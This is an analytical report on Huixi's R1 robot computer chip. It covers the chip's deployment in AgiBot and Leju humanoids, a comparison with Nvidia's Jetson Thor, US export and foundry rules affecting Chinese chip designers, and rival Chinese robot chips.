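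The broadcast gives some evidence of reliability. Eight robots worked for 64 hours, or 512 robot-hours in total, and the coverage mentions no computer failure. If there were none, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about one every 170 robot-hours, which a row of eight robots would reach in two days. The longer run, which 紫牛新闻 puts at 105 days by the end of the broadcast, is more reassuring, but AgiBot hasn't published the working hours or stoppages for that period.

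A proper test of the R1 would put it in half the robots and a different chip in the other half. If one chip caused failures on 0.02% of items and the other on 0.01%, each group would have to handle about 235,000 items to detect the difference reliably, which would take this line 160 days. Differences in cycle time and power use would show up within hours. Neither AgiBot nor Huixi has published such a comparison.

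### Two computers for one robot

AgiBot named a different chip in its own announcements about the G2. In *Comprehensive Performance Upgrade*, the company said the G2 would be the first mass-produced robot to use Nvidia's Jetson Thor as its "core domain controller". It expected 10 to 15% more battery life than with Nvidia's older Orin, and said Nvidia's software tools and documentation would make the robot easier for partners to adapt.

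The launch announcement of 16 October 2025 confirmed the choice of Thor, which, according to AgiBot (2025), lets the G2 run vision-language-action models and large language models on board. The robot's main models were AgiBot's own GO-1 and GE-1. GO-1 interprets the scene, plans and produces the movements. GE-1 predicts what will happen next so the robot can rehearse an action before carrying it out.

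Huixi began volume deliveries of its robot platform the same month. By September 2026, Gasgoo was reporting that the R1-based platform was being mass-produced and deployed in the G2.

AgiBot most likely builds the G2 in more than one version, which would make the two accounts compatible. The company had good reason to want a second supplier. It went from 5,000 robots to 15,000 in under seven months, and Yao Maoqing, who heads its embodied AI business, told 上观新闻 that supply emergencies took up most of his team's daily communication. AgiBot stationed an engineer at the supplier of one core G2 part for more than three months while output there rose fivefold. US export rules are another reason for a Chinese robot maker not to depend on Nvidia alone.

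Alternatively, a single robot may contain both chips. "Core domain controller" doesn't rule out a second computer, and the R1's 24 processor cores would suit motion control while Thor ran the large models. But Huixi sells the R1 as one computer for both jobs, so this would be an odd way to use it. Or AgiBot may have started with Thor and switched to the R1 during production.

AgiBot doesn't appear to have published how many G2s carry each chip or which models run on which chip. Moving GO-1 to the R1 would take the same compiler work as moving any other model written for Nvidia chips. Huixi's engineers have tested their own model, RhinoVLA, on a G2, but that doesn't show that AgiBot's customers use that model.

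The reports from Nanchang by 上观新闻, 高 and 紫牛新闻 also don't name the computer in the eight robots. Only Huixi says it was the R1. The claim is probably true of at least some of them, because it concerns a famous event at a named factory and AgiBot could easily contradict it. Huixi would be foolish to annoy its largest customer with a false claim just before a stock-market listing. But nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the eight had the R1.

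### More work for the G2

At Longcheer, the G2 now does assembly as well as loading, fitting speaker units on the production line, according to IT之家's *智元：精灵 G2 机器人在龙旗科技产线正式承担喇叭 BOX 安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026). AgiBot and Lens Technology, a maker of glass and components for phones, plan to put dozens of G2s on smartphone testing lines, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). In Shanghai, the first G2s completed a trial run at a car-electronics plant of the chip packager JCET, where they load and unload trays of chips for testing.

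All three pieces of news date from the last week of November and suggest real demand for the robot. How much Huixi gains depends on which computer the robots use, and Yicai's *智元机器人上岗芯片封测产线* (2026) doesn't specify this for the JCET robots.

AgiBot's production total doesn't show how many of its robots contain an R1 either. The 15,000 robots include several models: the 5,000th was a Lingxi X2, the 10,000th an Expedition A3 and the 15,000th a G2. It is not known how many are G2s, or how many of those G2s contain an R1.

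### A customer that owns shares

AgiBot became a Huixi shareholder in February 2026, after the deliveries had started. A customer that owns part of its supplier may be buying because the product is good or because the orders raise the value of its shares.

AgiBot's stake in Huixi is too small for that to matter. If large orders doubled Huixi's value, AgiBot's shares would gain only about RMB 4.3 million, and a production line stopped by a bad chip could easily cost more. AgiBot's purchases are therefore about as informative as those of a customer with no stake.

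AgiBot also often takes small stakes like this, so its investment does little to distinguish Huixi. It has invested directly in more than 20 companies in its industry, set up at least 17 joint ventures and created five subsidiaries, according to 罗 (2026) in *智元冲刺港股IPO，备战具身智能淘汰赛*.

A prospectus may eventually show how much AgiBot buys from Huixi. AgiBot said in July that it had started the process of listing in Hong Kong, according to 凤凰网科技's *智元启动赴港上市流程* (2026). Prospectuses there normally describe a company's largest suppliers, though often without naming them. Huixi's own prospectus should be more useful, because AgiBot probably accounts for a much larger share of Huixi's revenue than Huixi does of AgiBot's costs.

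### Leju, Zelos, X Square and XBOT

芯东西 lists AgiBot, Leju, X Square and Daxiao Robotics as companies that work with Huixi, and other reports name several more. "Working with" can mean anything from regular deliveries to a signed letter, so the table sorts the companies by what has actually happened.

| Company | Product | Public evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Genie G2 | Gasgoo reports volume deployment | Shipped |
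| Leju | Kuavo 4 Pro humanoid | Gasgoo reports volume deployment | Shipped |
| Zelos (九识智能) | Driverless delivery vehicles | 王 reports integration testing | Being adapted |
| X Square | Wall-OSS-0.5 model | Gasgoo reports that it runs on the R1 | Adapted |
| XBOT | X1 restaurant robot | Partnership agreement | Announced |
| Daxiao Robotics | Unspecified | 芯东西 lists it as a partner | Announced |
| LightWheel | Training data | Partnership agreement | Announced |

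After AgiBot, the best evidence of robots using the R1 comes from Leju, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots. Its Kuavo 4 Pro uses RoboR, Huixi's finished domain controller, not just the bare chip. At a Shanghai trade fair in July, several Kuavo robots unstacked goods, carried boxes and loaded parts for more than eight hours without human help. 金融界's *直击WAIC2026｜乐聚机器人携全栈国产化方案亮相，搭建真实场景展示“真干活”* (2026) reports that Leju is building a domestic computing base for its robots with Huixi and another supplier, 维泛智能.

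Leju's founder, Leng Xiaokun, sounded less satisfied a few weeks later. More than 95% of the Kuavo's core parts are Chinese. In *100多公里，珠三角极致压缩“研发—中试—量产”距离 万台级人形机器人一星期就能量产下线*, 孙 and 扶 (2026) asked him about the rest, and he named high-end chips and on-board computing. He said these still trail the best in the world, with the biggest gap in developer tools and community. He described the work with Huixi and 维泛智能 as an effort to supply the last missing piece.

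That is hard to reconcile with the whole robot range having already moved to Huixi's computer. Some Kuavos probably have RoboR while others still use foreign computers. The interview is valuable because Leng had no obvious reason to play down a partner, and because the weakness he described is in software, where Huixi's engineers also found most of their speed gains.

Leju and X Square, which buy from Huixi, also use development kits from D-Robotics, a rival chip supplier, according to Xinhua's *“十骏”腾跃向未来* (2026). Robot makers often try several computers before choosing one for mass production, and a development kit costs little compared with a redesign.

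Wall-OSS-0.5 is X Square's model, so running it on the R1 shows that Huixi's compiler can handle a network that Huixi's own engineers didn't design. It is unclear how much those engineers had to help, and X Square hasn't said that it will put the R1 in its robots.

Zelos is in a different market, one more familiar to Huixi because driverless vans have much the same needs as the cars the R1 was designed for. But the integration testing that 王 reports comes before an order and may not lead to one.

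XBOT is at an even earlier stage. Under their September 2026 agreement, Huixi and XBOT will adapt XBOT's X1 and later robots to the R1 MAX. Gasgoo reports that XBOT ships and installs 150 to 200 units a month. That figure does not measure Huixi's sales, because those robots were already shipping when the adaptation was still a plan.

LightWheel collects data on human behaviour for training robots. Gasgoo's *LightWheel and Huixi Technology Form Strategic Partnership* (2026) describes its agreement with Huixi, which is meant to link training data with computing on the robot. The agreement may help Huixi's customers train their models, but LightWheel isn't really a customer itself, since no purchase of chips has been announced.

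The table leaves out Galbot because there are no reports of a Galbot product using the R1. Galbot did buy Huixi shares in February, and Huixi tested RhinoVLA on a Galbot robot.

### How many chips Huixi may have sold

Huixi has not published unit sales, revenue, prices or orders for the R1. 芯东西 reports only that shipments "continue to grow", and Huixi Technology mentions deliveries to "multiple" customers. Huixi started volume deliveries in October 2025, and both statements could be true even if it has sold only a few hundred units since.

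AgiBot expects to deliver more than 1,000 robots to semiconductor plants, car-parts makers, warehouses and service businesses by the end of 2026. If each robot had one R1, Huixi would need 13 wafers to supply 1,000 robots, at the estimated 80 chips per wafer, plus a few more to allow for defects.

Suppose, for illustration, that Huixi charges RMB 10,000 for a complete computer. Those 1,000 robots would bring in RMB 10 million. If XBOT switched its entire output of 150 to 200 robots a month to the R1, that would add RMB 18 to 24 million a year.

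One of Huixi's two routes to a STAR Market listing requires annual revenue of RMB 500 million. At the same price of RMB 10,000 each, Huixi would have to sell 50,000 computers a year, more than three times the number of robots of all types that AgiBot had built by June 2026. Even at RMB 30,000 each, it would have to sell almost 17,000. Unless Huixi has large orders that it hasn't announced, or earns a lot from engineering work, it will probably have to list by the other route, which requires a market value of RMB 10 billion.

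## Nvidia's Jetson Thor and US export rules

A robot maker considering the R1 will usually compare it with Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in August 2025, two months before Huixi began volume deliveries of its robot platform. Thor comes as a module in two main versions, the full T5000 and the T4000, which has fewer graphics cores, half the memory and a lower power limit.

The Thor specifications below come from Nvidia, and those for the T4000 were preliminary when published. Peak speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and "dense" means the chip does not skip zeros.

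| | Thor T5000 | Thor T4000 | Huixi R1 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit peak, skipping zeros | 2,070 | 1,200 | Unpublished |
| 4-bit peak, dense | 1,035 | 600 | Unpublished |
| 8-bit peak, dense | 517 | 300 | 500, if dense |
| Memory | 128 GB | 64 GB | Unpublished |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s | About 200 GB/s |
| Processor cores | 14 Neoverse-V3AE | 12 Neoverse-V3AE | 24 Cortex-A78AE |
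| Power | 40–130 W | 40–70 W | Unpublished |
| Price each for 1,000 | $4,999 | $2,999 | Unpublished |

### From 2,070 to 517

Most of the fourfold gap between the headline speed figures for Thor (2,070) and the R1 (500) comes from how the two companies count.

Thor's rating of 2,070 teraflops is for 4-bit calculations with sparsity, which means the chip skips zeros. Nvidia's chips reach that speed only if two of every four neighbouring weights in a model are zero. A developer has to set half the weights to zero in that pattern and usually retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy.

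Halving once for sparsity and once for 8-bit numbers leaves about 517, Nvidia's rate for dense FP8. The R1's figure is for 8-bit integers (INT8), for which Nvidia gives only Thor's sparse rate. That rate is 1,035, the same as for sparse FP8, so the dense INT8 rate is presumably also 517.

On this basis Thor leads by 3% if Huixi's 500 TOPS is a dense figure, which is unclear. If the figure assumes sparsity, the R1's dense peak is 250 TOPS and Thor is twice as fast. Huixi had some reason to count with sparsity, because Nvidia's advertised 275 TOPS for Orin, the chip the R1 originally competed with, also assumes it.

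Thor's advertised gain over Orin is larger than its measured gain partly because Nvidia's "7.5 times" (2,070 ÷ 275) compares 4-bit operations on Thor with 8-bit operations on Orin. With 8-bit operations on both chips, the gain is 3.8 times (1,035 ÷ 275), much closer to the 2.74 times that Nvidia measured with GR00T N1.5.

### What the peak leaves out

Thor's memory bandwidth is 37% higher than the R1's, and its support for 4-bit arithmetic widens the lead. Thor can load 546 billion weights a second at 4 bits each, while the R1 can load 200 billion at the 8 bits Huixi uses for RhinoVLA. Reading the weights for ten passes of RhinoVLA's action expert would take about 20 ms on the R1, 15 ms on Thor at 8 bits and 7 ms on Thor at 4 bits. The 7 ms figure assumes that the robot still moves accurately with 4-bit weights, which its maker would have to test.

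Neither company has published a fair comparison, which would run the same tuned model on both chips. The nearest comparison uses two different models. Xu and colleagues reduced π0.5's time per pass to 44 ms on Thor, while Huixi's engineers reduced RhinoVLA's to 85.54 ms on the R1. π0.5 needs more computation because it turns each image into 256 tokens instead of 64, so Thor seems to do more work in about half the time. This ratio is rough because the tests may have differed in the number of cameras, the precision and the number of refinement passes, but it is hard to reconcile with a 3% difference in peak speed.

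Robots that talk also need a language model, and memory bandwidth can limit how fast it runs. Nvidia measured 150.8 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on Thor and 112.3 on Orin. Thor was 1.34 times as fast, which is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths. Other models gained much more, up to 4.87 times for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, so bandwidth isn't always the limit. The R1 has about the same bandwidth as Orin, so it would probably run a model like Llama 3.1 8B no faster.

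Thor has fewer processor cores than the R1, 14 against 24, but they are a newer and faster type. AgiBot puts Thor's processor performance at 3.1 times that of Orin, the previous generation. Orin has 12 cores of the same type as the R1's, so at similar clock speeds the R1 has about twice Orin's performance, and Thor would be roughly 50% faster than the R1.

Either chip could be more power-efficient, depending on how much power the R1 draws. At its 130 W limit, Thor performs about 4 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second per watt. The R1 would match that if it drew 126 W at its full 500 TOPS, and would be more efficient if it drew less. At full power, Thor alone would empty a 1 kWh battery in under eight hours.

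Software is probably Nvidia's largest advantage. Thor can split its graphics processor into isolated partitions, so running a language model can't slow down the network that moves a robot's arm. Another feature sends camera data over Ethernet straight into the graphics processor's memory, which saves processor time. Huixi could build equivalents, and its eight accelerator cores may already allow some separation of tasks, but it can't quickly build a comparable user base. Nvidia counts more than 2 million developers who use its technology for robotics, and more than 1,000 companies sell software, circuit boards, sensors and services for its Jetson modules.

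### The July price rise

At launch, the T5000 cost $2,999 each for 1,000 units, and the developer kit, a complete computer for engineers, cost $3,499. In July 2026 Nvidia raised the price of the T5000 to $4,999, the developer kit to $5,499, and the T4000 from $1,999 to $2,999. The new prices appeared on Nvidia's pricing page without explanation, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia's sales page, *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*, still lists the kit at $5,499.

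Rising memory prices may explain the increases. The T5000, which has 128 GB of memory, went up by $2,000, and the T4000, which has 64 GB, went up by $1,000, so both rose by $15.63 per gigabyte. Connect Tech, a Canadian company that builds computers around Nvidia's modules, says memory prices rose by 50 to 55% in one quarter of 2026. But memory may not be the whole explanation, because Nvidia also raised the price of the old 4 GB Jetson Nano by $100, or $25 per gigabyte.

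If memory is the main cause, the price rise helps Huixi less than it seems to. An R1 also needs memory, which Huixi or its customer has to buy on the same market. If its memory cost per gigabyte rose as much as Nvidia's prices did, an R1 computer with 64 GB would also have become about $1,000 more expensive. Huixi gains only if its customers can manage with less memory than Thor includes. RhinoVLA's weights take up only a few gigabytes, so many customers probably can.

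At the exchange rate in Huixi's announcement, a T5000 costs about RMB 34,000 before tax. Zhou Jian, chairman of the humanoid maker UBTech, has said foreign chips account for about a third of a robot's hardware cost (赵, 2026, *世界模型之下，国产芯片的两场硬仗*).

Huixi has not published a price for the R1, so outsiders cannot tell how much a customer would save. Whether switching is worthwhile also depends on volume. If a robot maker saved RMB 10,000 per robot but had to spend RMB 5 million on moving its software to the R1, it would break even after 500 robots. AgiBot can reach that number easily, but a start-up that builds 100 robots a year would need five years. Huixi therefore needs a few large customers more than many small ones.

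Nvidia is also moving into cheaper products. In July it announced two smaller modules, the T3000 and the T2000 (Robotics 24/7, *NVIDIA adds new Jetson Thor computers to advance mainstream robotics*, 2026). 赵 expects them on the market in the first quarter of 2027. The T2000 has 16 GB of memory and peaks at 400 trillion 4-bit operations a second. If that figure assumes sparsity, as Nvidia's other headline figures for Thor do, the dense 8-bit rate is about 100 trillion. Huixi's cheaper chip, the R1 PRO, peaks at 375 trillion.

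On paper, the R1 PRO is well ahead in that comparison. But the T2000 runs the same software as the larger Thor modules, so a company that develops on a T5000 can later put a T2000 in its simpler robots with little extra work. Connect Tech also says that one version of the T3000 will have functional safety certification at launch, which would weaken one of the selling points the R1 gets from its origins as a car chip.

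### Nvidia's 67%

In July 2026, VeriSilicon chairman Dai Weimin presented an estimate that Nvidia has about 67% of the market for robot SoCs and Chinese suppliers have about 5%, according to 赵. VeriSilicon sells chip designs and design services, largely to Chinese companies, so Dai has an interest in showing how much room they have to grow.

The estimate depends heavily on which robots are included, and 赵 doesn't specify them. One Chinese supplier, D-Robotics, has shipped more than 8 million chips in its main product line, whose early growth came from robot vacuum cleaners. If the estimate included household robots and counted units, the Chinese share would almost certainly be far above 5%. The estimate probably measures revenue or covers only more powerful computers.

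The figures are believable as a rough guide to the market for robots like the Genie G2. If they are roughly right, Huixi's share must be below 5%, because it splits that part of the market with several Chinese competitors.

### Can Nvidia sell Thor in China?

US export rules don't currently seem to stop Nvidia from selling Thor to Chinese robot makers. If they did, these shares could change quickly.

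The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates AI chips by "total processing performance":

total processing performance = dense trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the limits. A chip designed or marketed for data centres can need a licence for China at quite a low score, depending on its performance per square millimetre. Other chips need one only at a score of 4,800 or more.

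Thor's score is 517.5 × 8 = 4,140, and the 4-bit rate gives the same result. That is 14% below the limit, and Nvidia markets Thor for robots, so selling it to an ordinary Chinese customer shouldn't require a licence. This doesn't apply to companies on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. The conclusion is based on published speeds, not an official classification, but it is consistent with AgiBot's public announcement that the G2 would use Thor. AgiBot would be unlikely to announce that if it expected trouble getting the modules.

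Even a licence requirement would not automatically end sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for some chips that score below 21,000, and Thor scores far below that.

Thor is close enough to the 4,800 limit that a successor only 16% faster would reach it, and Nvidia's new generations usually improve by much more than that. The US government could also lower the limit. Chinese robot makers can therefore buy Thor today but can't count on being able to buy its successor, which is a stronger argument for a domestic chip than any current shortage.

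The R1 scores 500 × 8 = 4,000, or half that if its 500 TOPS figure is for sparse computation. On performance alone, it would be no more restricted than Thor. But BIS is much stricter about chips that Chinese designers like Huixi order from outside manufacturers.

### The rule for foreign foundries

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The leading foundries outside China, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, use American equipment and software, so US export rules can apply to chips made in Taiwan for a customer in Beijing.

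Until January 2025, a foundry had to judge from its customer's information whether a chip exceeded the performance limits. BIS offered a few warning signs, including a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in data-centre chips. BIS then concluded that some customers lied about performance and that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and have another company combine several in one package.

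BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore turned the burden of proof around. Foundries and packaging companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise in one of three ways:

- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or is based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and agrees to extra reporting. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia.
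- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the count. There were 24 of these, including TSMC and Samsung.

The presumption covers logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, including the 7-nanometre R1. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

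Huixi can't use the first of the three exceptions because BIS excludes any designer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS argues that companies there might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

The other two don't help with the R1 either. Huixi has said the chip has up to 45 billion transistors, and if the actual count is close to that, it exceeds even the 2029 limit. Splitting the design into two dies wouldn't help, since the limit applies to the whole package. Selling it as an R1 PRO wouldn't help either if that is the same die with some cores switched off, because the transistors are still there.

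A foundry that can't use one of the three exceptions must also treat Huixi's R1 as a data-centre chip, even though it is made for robots. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the presumption has two parts, that the chip exceeds the performance limits and that it is meant for data centres.

### What changed on 16 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed the remaining gap for Chinese designers. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, less than four weeks after Huixi announced its financing, and it took effect on 19 November.

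Designers can no longer rely on a transistor count if they or their ultimate parents are based in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from using front companies in South-East Asia to order AI chips in pieces that each stay under the limit. All these designers must now qualify as approved or authorised. BIS had already ruled that out for Chinese designers, so their only option now is a licence.

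The table shows how the rules apply to the R1 and to a hypothetical smaller Huixi chip, assuming a foreign foundry makes both at 7 nanometres.

| Period | R1, 45 billion transistors | Smaller chip, 25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before 31 January 2025 | Below the 50 billion warning sign | Below the warning sign |
| 31 January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Licence needed | No licence if the foundry or an approved packager confirms the count |
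| From 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The November rule probably changed nothing for the R1, but it may have disrupted Huixi's plans for its next generation of chips, the first purpose of the October financing. Before November, Huixi could have designed a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors on a more modern process and ordered it from TSMC. That chip could have suited a VLA model better than the R1 does, with more memory bandwidth and fewer arithmetic units. Under the new rule, Huixi can't order a chip on such a process from TSMC, whatever its transistor count.

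Huixi could ask a foundry to apply for a licence. The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review might cover a chip that scores 4,000, but BIS wrote it for exports of finished products such as Nvidia's and may not extend it to chips designed by a Chinese company. A chip takes years to develop, so Huixi can hardly design one around a licence it might never get. The only other way to stay with a foreign foundry is to use an older process above 16 nanometres, but a chip with the R1's performance would then be far too large and power-hungry for a robot.

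The rule could still change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Foundries and packaging companies that lose orders have a reason to object, but they are more likely to win concessions for customers in Singapore or Brazil than in Beijing.

The rule also affects how Chinese companies train their models. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they provide more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China. An H100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. A robot company that rents a few dozen chips abroad is unlikely to push a data centre over the limit by itself, but the limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. The limit does not affect running a finished model on a robot.

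### Who makes the R1

The foundry that makes the R1 matters more to Huixi's future than most of the chip's specifications, but its identity is unclear. The dates narrow the possibilities. Huixi launched the chip in October 2024, when a foreign foundry could still accept the order after its own checks. Volume deliveries to robot makers began in October 2025, nearly nine months after the licence requirement took effect.

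If a foreign foundry made the chip before February 2025, Huixi would be selling from stock. That stock could last quite a while, because robots need so few chips. At an estimated 80 dies per wafer, 500 wafers would give 40,000 chips before defects. Huixi had prepared for the much larger car market, so it may well have ordered more chips than robot makers have bought so far. But it couldn't replace them once they ran out.

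If a foreign foundry made Huixi's chip under a US licence, Huixi would have modern production and a legal supply, but the US government could revoke the licence at any time. Such a licence also seems unlikely, since the foundry rule exists largely to stop orders like this one.

**A Chinese foundry makes it.** The obvious candidate is SMIC, China's largest. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that SMIC made the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone on the third generation of its 7-nanometre-class process, so it can make chips of this class for a high-volume product. However, the R1 is much larger than a phone processor, and the share of chips that work falls considerably as chips get larger.

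In the simplest model, defects land randomly on the wafer and a single one ruins a chip, so

share of good chips = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²).

The R1's area is probably about 6.9 cm². SMIC doesn't publish its defect rates or wafer prices, so the ones used here are illustrative. At 0.1 defects per cm², which would be good for a mature process, half the chips would work and a wafer would yield 40 good ones. At 0.3, only 13% would work and a wafer would yield 10. If a wafer cost RMB 70,000, each good chip would cost RMB 1,750 in the first case and RMB 7,000 in the second.

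Even RMB 7,000 is only about a fifth of the price of a T5000 module, so poor yields wouldn't necessarily make the R1 uncompetitive. Huixi could also sell some of the damaged chips as the R1 PRO. The PRO's launch in August 2026 is very weak evidence that Huixi moved to a foundry with more defects, because chipmakers also sell partly disabled chips from good foundries.

Manufacturing capacity would be a smaller problem for Huixi than for makers of data-centre chips. To sell the 50,000 computers a year that might bring in RMB 500 million, Huixi would need 1,250 wafers a year at the better yield and 5,000 at the worse one, or at most about 420 a month. SMIC might still give priority to a much larger customer such as Huawei, and Huixi's state shareholders could help it negotiate for capacity.

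**Huixi may have started making the R1 abroad and then moved production to China.** This would explain both the launch date and the continued deliveries, but it would have been expensive. Foundries have different design rules, so engineers would have had to redo much of the physical layout, order new masks and test the chip again. Huixi would have had less than a year to do this between the new rule and its first volume deliveries, unless it had started early or used stock in the meantime.

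A Chinese foundry seems the most likely source for future chips, whoever made the first ones. The state funds that invested in October must have asked about this, and they probably would not have funded a new chip that nobody could legally make. The prospectus should clarify this, since a company that depends on one foundry normally has to describe the risk, even if it doesn't name the supplier.

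### What "self-controllable" supply would require

Chinese officials and companies use the phrase *zizhu kekong*, or "self-controllable", for technology that foreign governments can't cut off. A Chinese brand alone doesn't meet that standard. An R1 made by a Taiwanese foundry would protect a robot maker against losing access to Nvidia, but its production would still depend on the US government. At the moment it would be in a worse position than Thor, which Nvidia can apparently sell in China without a licence.

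Huixi controls the design of the accelerator, its instruction set and the compiler, so no foreign company can stop it from supporting the R1 or developing it further. But the general processor cores come from Arm, a British company. Existing licences normally let a designer keep making a chip it has already finished. For a new chip with newer cores, Huixi would need either a new licence or a switch to the open RISC-V instruction set, and the switch would force customers to rebuild and retest their control programs.

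Three companies dominate the market for the software that engineers use to lay out and check chips with billions of transistors. Two are American, and the third is German-owned and based in the United States. Chinese alternatives exist for many steps, but changing tools mid-project is risky.

Chipmakers that manufacture in China don't need a foreign foundry, but they still depend on foreign equipment. SMIC's advanced lines use lithography machines from the Netherlands and other tools from Japan and the United States, all of which need spare parts and maintenance. US rules also formally apply to some transfers within China of chips made with American technology. The US government can't easily block a delivery from Shanghai to Beijing, but it can put companies on the Entity List or restrict the supply of parts.

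Memory is easier to replace. The R1 has a bandwidth of about 200 GB/s, which ordinary low-power memory of the kind used in phones can provide. At least one Chinese manufacturer, CXMT, makes this kind of memory. Huixi would have to test the Chinese memory with the R1 and secure enough of it while prices are high.

No Chinese chip at 7 nanometres is likely to meet all these conditions soon, but robot makers can still protect themselves reasonably well with a chip that meets only some of them. A robot maker that keeps its software running on both Thor and the R1, and holds six months of finished modules in stock, could keep going long enough to switch if it lost either supplier. To do this, it needs to know where Huixi's chips come from and how many are in the warehouse.

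## Rival Chinese robot chips

Most Chinese robot chips began in other products, which 赵 identifies as driver assistance, connected household devices and small AI computers. Huixi's R1 fits that pattern, and so does its most direct competitor, D-Robotics, which had sold millions of chips before it turned to humanoids.

### D-Robotics

D-Robotics, a spin-off from the car-chip company Horizon Robotics, was a year old when it raised its first large round (Dou, 2025, *Chip Designer Spun Off From China's Horizon Robotics Raises USD100 Million*). Horizon still supplies the design of the circuits that do the AI arithmetic. D-Robotics' early business was chips for robot vacuum cleaners. Su Zhizhong, who runs Horizon's robotics laboratory, told 赵 that anyone who has bought a robot vacuum for more than RMB 2,500 probably has a D-Robotics chip at home.

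Total shipments passed 5 million by 2024 and 8 million in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *地瓜机器人C轮融资4亿美元*. The increase works out to roughly 2 million chips a year, presumably almost all of them cheap ones for vacuum cleaners and cameras.

D-Robotics launched two chips for more capable robots in 2025: the S100 in June, with versions rated at 80 and 128 TOPS, and the S600 in November. The S600 peaks at 560 TOPS in INT8, 12% more than the R1, but peak TOPS is a poor guide to how fast either chip runs a VLA. The three ratings match those of Horizon's Journey 6E, 6M and 6P car chips, so the S series is very likely the same silicon or a close relative. Unlike the R1, Horizon's chips are in cars on the road, and their sales help pay for the design.

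D-Robotics says more than 20 leading companies, including UBTech, X Square and TARS, adopted the S600 within half a year, and that it now covers over 50% of customers in embodied AI. Both figures come from its own announcement, reprinted in 财经网's *地瓜机器人完成4亿美元C轮融资，助推机器人产业进入品类爆发期* (2026). If the 50% refers to those 20-odd companies, D-Robotics counts fewer than 60 potential customers in the field. One robot company can appear on several suppliers' lists. X Square's Wall-OSS-0.5 model, for example, also runs on Huixi's R1.

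According to the announcement, most of these projects have reached volume shipments, but the three that 钛媒体 describes in detail had not by September. TARS planned to use the S600 in its A3 robot, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center planned to start volume deliveries of its Tien Kung 3.0 later in the year, and a Shanghai company expected to finish trials of its 灵龙 2.0 in the third quarter. S600 sales may therefore have been small then.

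In November the robot maker Rokae agreed to use the S600 in two-armed and wheeled robots. Rokae's 10,000th individual robot arm had left the factory six weeks earlier, according to 紫牛新闻's *地瓜机器人与珞石机器人达成合作，已万台级交付的双臂及轮式机器人将搭载旭日S600* (2026), though the headline implies that the company had delivered 10,000 two-armed and wheeled robots. Rokae's motion-control software runs on the S600 alongside the AI model, so the robot needs no separate control box. Huixi promises the same of the R1 MAX.

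D-Robotics has also raised more money than Huixi. It raised USD 100 million in May 2025, 120 million in March 2026, 150 million in April and 400 million in September, in a round led by the South Korean investor Mirae Asset. At the exchange rate in Huixi's announcement, the three 2026 rounds total about RMB 4.5 billion, 1.8 times what Huixi raised that year. Cathay Capital, which knew Huixi from the inside, invested in both companies within five weeks, so it evidently did not consider the contest between them settled.

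### Rockchip and Houmo

Rockchip competes at the cheaper end of the market. Unitree and Deep Robotics already use its RK3588, a general-purpose SoC, in their robots, mainly for motion control. For VLA models, Rockchip adds a second chip, the RK1828, which has 20 TOPS and 5 GB of fast memory stacked on the processor. At a trade conference in September 2026, the two chips controlled a robot arm that recognised, located and picked up workpieces.

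Twenty TOPS sounds hopeless next to the R1's 500, but the practical gap could be much smaller. RhinoVLA's 2.5 GB of 8-bit weights would fit in the RK1828's memory. Its vision encoder and language model need about 1.0 trillion operations per pass, which the R1 completes in 45 ms. If the RK1828 sustained 40% of its peak, the rate that Huixi's engineers assumed for Nvidia's Orin, it would need

1.0 trillion ÷ (20 trillion × 0.4) = 125 ms,

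or 250 ms if the 20 TOPS is an 8-bit figure and the chip runs at half that rate in 16 bits. So a chip with a twenty-fifth of the R1's advertised computing power might take three to six times as long over these two stages. That is too slow for Huixi's target of 10 passes a second, but it may be fast enough for a robot that sorts parcels at an easy pace. A robot maker that already uses the RK3588 could also add the second chip and keep its motion-control software, whereas a move to the R1 would mean replacing the main computer.

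Houmo, founded in 2020, also sells a co-processor. Its M50 delivers 160 TOPS in INT8 and uses "computing in memory", multiplying inside or right beside the memory cells to avoid moving data. This ought to suit VLAs, which spend much of their time fetching weights, but a model of several gigabytes is too large for such cells, so most of its weights would probably still have to come from separate memory.

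Customers have chosen the M50 for more than 150 products in less than a year of volume production, but few of these seem to be robots. Houmo designed the chip for AI-capable personal computers, which have sold slowly, and then found unexpected demand for it in small servers and computers that run AI agents. Its technology chief, Wang Zhenjiang, told Zhao that Houmo prefers a co-processor that works with any main chip because robot makers' needs differ so much.

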